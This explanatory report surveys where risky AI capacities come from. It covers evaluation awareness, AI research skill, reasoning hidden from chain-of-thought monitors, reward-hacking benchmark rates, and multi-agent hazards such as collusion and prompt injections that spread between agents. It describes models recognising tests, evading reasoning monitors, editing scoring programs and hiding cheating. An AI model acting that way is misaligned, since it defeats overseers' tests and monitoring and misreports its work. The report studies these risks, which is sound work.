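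A bigger team doesn't lengthen the time horizon as METR defines it. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand. Good shared records might let a team do this too, and the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem sustained a chain of dependent steps for more than a day. METR's original tasks can't test this because none involved other autonomous agents.

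### Knowing when it is being tested

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Evaluators worry most about evaluation awareness, the part that lets a model recognise a test. Developers usually measure it by counting the runs in which a model writes that it might be in a test. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of the runs of one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions with the coding tool Codex that OpenAI analysed. The figures come from Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian report.

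A model's ability to recognize tests shows in the difference between how often it suspects a test during tests and during real sessions. A model that always suspected a test would score 100% on tests without being able to tell them from real sessions. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 70% of tests and 15% of real sessions. If half of all its sessions were tests, its suspicions would be right 82% of the time. But if only one session in a thousand is a test, which is closer to how companies use a released model, they would be right about once in 200 cases. A model that behaved worse whenever it thought it was unobserved would still do a lot of harm, because it would usually be right to assume that a session was real. Counting written suspicions also misses any that a model doesn't write down.

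A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of metagaming, in which a model reasons about what its evaluators want. Models that did this a lot obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's explanation is that behaviour depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for, so a model might proceed despite a warning because it assumes the test is about persistence. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for ranking them.

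OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also finds that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies that reveal an environment is artificial.

It's hard to say which stage of training teaches a model about its own situation. The web contains a great deal about AI tests, so pretraining must supply some of the knowledge. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2024 study by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, suggests that later training matters too. Models tuned to act as assistants beat their own base models on questions about their situation, but did no better on general knowledge. Connection to other agents has no obvious part in this, except that one agent could tell the others what it had noticed.

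### Learning after release

Larger pretraining runs don't supply this capacity, and an agent's notes supply only part of it.

Models have become better at learning within a single long job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models 40 hours of computing on one chip to solve an AI research problem by running experiments. After the thirtieth hour, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models, such as o1, mostly made small adjustments to their first working solution. Most of the models had the same kind of scaffold, so the longer improvement came from better models. However, this improvement stops when the job ends.

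A network can change when owners connect new agents to it, even if the existing agents stay the same. Test results for each existing agent would then still be valid, but results for the whole network would be out of date. Connection does supply this capacity to change, though on Moltbook it produced very little that resembled learning.

### Improving AI

AI research depends on implementation, which means writing code and running experiments, and on research taste, which means choosing what to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn isolated the experimental part of taste by having the model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and training small language models. Twenty-four human experts, at least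 two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

The main score is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that took an expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, so it would typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours, though the confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

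The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Measured as progress beyond a naive solution, with the expert's result counting as 1, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two findings are compatible because a model can reach the expert's level quickly and then improve little on that result in the remaining hours.

The models didn't invent any new components, either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions with the published literature. Some followed a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few modified a known part, but none contained a new one. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts hardly did better. Only 8% of their submissions modified a known part, and the rest followed or combined existing methods. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement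 from luck, since Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The tasks come with a clear score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the earlier step of choosing what to study. Its agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The agents fell well short, because they could find the directions a field would take but had trouble turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. The test rewards agreement with human researchers, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score lower.

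AI agents can also be compared with people by cost. METR's expenditure horizon, explained in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons of the six models tested ranged from $0 to $3,300, and a person was better value on budgets above a model's horizon. These models are older than the leaders in *TasteVal*.

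Evidence from inside one company is more dramatic but harder to check. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, on abilities that are easy to measure. Rodriguez gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just below the pace, two years of progress in one, at which Anthropic has promised stricter precautions. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version of METR's study, including much of what METR found most convincing. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up research,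 "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

Pretraining can't be the whole cause of better research ability. The break in Jaffe and Sherburn's trend comes with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about two months before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, and GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. More thinking may have helped. Opus 5's multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 when a modified scaffold made it keep reasoning while its experiments ran, although chance could account for that. Splitting the work between two agents made no measurable difference. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as one of a pair and 0.80 alone.

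Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI research might speed itself up. This raised the model's probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that ability on one-chip experiments with quick, clear feedback grows as fast as ability on the huge experiments that companies run, and it leaves out the choice of which problems to work on.

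### Reasoning without showing it

Many developers have a second model read an agent's chain of thought and raise an alarm if the text mentions, say, deleting a log. This check fails if the agent can do the dangerous part of its thinking without writing it down, or if it can control what it writes.

OpenAI measured models' no-CoT capability and controllability in Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* No-CoT capability is how well a model does when it has to answer without writing any reasoning. Controllability is how well it can obey instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word while working through a genetics problem. Lower pretraining loss and some changes to a model's design improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability.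 Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor would miss, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

Silent reasoning has improved faster than forecasters expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, from mathematics only, is 30 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their tests were nearly too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so their estimate is rough.

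The ability to reason without writing out the steps is the clearest case of a capacity that improves with pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss reliably do more of this reasoning. draganover also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so does more silent computation per token. Better data, like greater size, can lower loss, so a small model might gain the ability too.

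Models' ability to control their written reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated their lack of control as a safeguard. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried information about their final output. Monitoring improved in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and to some extent in ordinary models.

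Connecting agents doesn't teach them to reason silently, but silent reasoning weakens one argument for networks. Tomašev and colleagues hoped that overseers could read the messages between agents more easily than the calculations inside a single model, but the more each agent can work out between messages, the less overseers can learn from the messages.

### What models can do and what they choose to do

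Most of these measures concern ability, but safety depends as much on propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Reward hacking shows the difference. A model that reward hacks gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by editing the scoring program. In 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* showed that models doing this understood what users wanted. When METR asked, the models disavowed the tactics they had been using.

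The security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It tested models in 25 scenarios that offered chances to cheat, and cheating rates varied greatly between models, iAfrica reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
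| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several open-weight models were among the worst. Strong models need not cheat more, since the model that cheated least is one of the strongest available. The model that cheated most is probably not the largest, because "Flash" is Google's label for its smaller, faster models.

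The table can't show that greater size makes models honest, though, because the models also differ in training data, in how their developers rewarded them and in how much effort went into discouraging cheating. A low score might also come partly from recognising the test, which GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually good at. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model with the same data and reinforcement learning, then test them all in the same scenarios. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require training one base model in several ways.

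A second ranking, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, differs in places. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, with Gemini and DeepSeek at 75% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. No OpenAI model placed in the first two, although GPT-6.2 Astra may not have been tested. The rates depend on how tempting the scenarios are. In both rankings, Grok cheats far more than Claude.

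Reinforcement learning is the most likely reason models cheat, because it rewards whatever passes the check, and a shortcut often passes. IT Brew links cheating to rewards that a program can verify, the same kind that drove the gains in coding and mathematics. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that training can teach models to hide cheating from monitors. Instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore them even while mentioning them in their reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that in 72% of cases the model wrote out a justification, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate solution. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see those cases, which is a good reason to worry about models that need to write less of it.

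Even if each agent rarely cheats, a team of agents can have a high rate of cheating. If 20 agents each did one part of a job and each cheated independently 0.8% of the time, at least one would cheat in 15% of jobs. If each cheated 4.1% of the time, that would rise to 57%. Real work offers fewer temptations to cheat than scenarios built around them, so actual rates should be lower.

### Hazards that belong to the group

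*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists dangers that arise from how agents interact. Some would remain even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

Collusion is the best-documented hazard of connection, and it needs neither great intelligence nor a shared plan. Two petrol stations might each use software that maximises its own profit. If each program learns that the other matches any price cut within minutes, neither gains by cutting, and both prices drift upwards. No one told the programs to cooperate, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. Economists led by Stephanie Assad found this pattern in Germany, where, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents running on language models also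 arrived at prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

Failures can cascade from one agent to the next. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales so quickly that American share prices fell by about 9%, then mostly recovered within the hour. Among language models, a planted instruction can spread if it includes an order to pass it on.

Gray Swan's figures on such attacks help show when this would get out of control. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the last figure from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Suppose, for simplicity, that these rates are the chance that a compromised agent compromises each agent it contacts. If every agent contacts 20 others, a compromised Gemini agent would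 pass the attack to 0.46 others on average, and the outbreak would die out after about two agents. A Nemotron agent would pass it to 19. If each agent had more than 43 contacts, even the Gemini network would sustain an outbreak, because 43 × 2.3% is about 1. The same agent may therefore be safe enough in a small group but unsafe in a large one.

The evidence for this comes mostly from simulations. In 2024 Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and a single doctored image compromised nearly all of them. The agents were copies of one model and shared its weakness, so the result is close to a worst case. A network of varied models would limit the spread somewhat.

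Responsibility is unclear when harm comes from several agents with different owners. It is fairly simple to assign when there is one owner. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But if a traveller's agent books through a broker's agent, which relies on a third company's agent for visa rules, and the traveller is turned away at the border, each owner can blame another, and the logs may be held by three different companies. The evidence for this hazard is mainly legal reasoning and analogy. One practical example is Moltbook, where researchers had trouble establishing whether agents or their owners were behind some of the best-known posts.

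Developers have begun to test for part of this. OpenAI checks whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. This is a useful measure of how easily one agent can be led astray, but it would not detect coordination without messages, as can happen between two petrol stations.

Hammond and colleagues also consider emergent agency, in which a group behaves as though it had goals that none of its members has. The pricing programs are a modest example, because together they act like a cartel although nobody set one up. A network that makes long-term plans would go far beyond this. The groups that have carried out long plans so far all had a person or an orchestrator to set the goal.

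### Where each capacity comes from

The evidence supports some of these links much better than others.

| Capacity or hazard | What mainly seems to produce it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal consistently | A goal from a person or scaffold, and training to achieve results. Larger models make more consistent choices in short questions | Weak, because the studies measure different things and partly conflict |
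| Working over long periods | Reinforcement learning, with help from pretraining and the scaffold | Strong for software that a program can check, weak for work that needs judgement |
| Knowing when it is being tested | Probably web text and later training | Good evidence that models do it, weak evidence of the cause |
| Learning after release | Notes kept by the scaffold, and changes in a network's membership | Strong that a larger pretraining run does not supply it |
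| Improving AI | Better models and more computing for thought | Moderate for designing experiments, weak for choosing problems |
| Reasoning without showing it | Lower pretraining loss and changes in model design | Fairly strong, with the best data from OpenAI |
| Cheating | Probably reinforcement learning, and how hard developers try to prevent it | Strong that rates differ, weak on the cause |
| Collusion | Connection between agents that each pursue their own gain | Moderate, from real markets and experiments |
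| Cascading failure | Many connections and shared weaknesses | Moderate, from trading and simulations |
| Unclear responsibility | Connection between agents with different owners | Weak, mostly legal reasoning |
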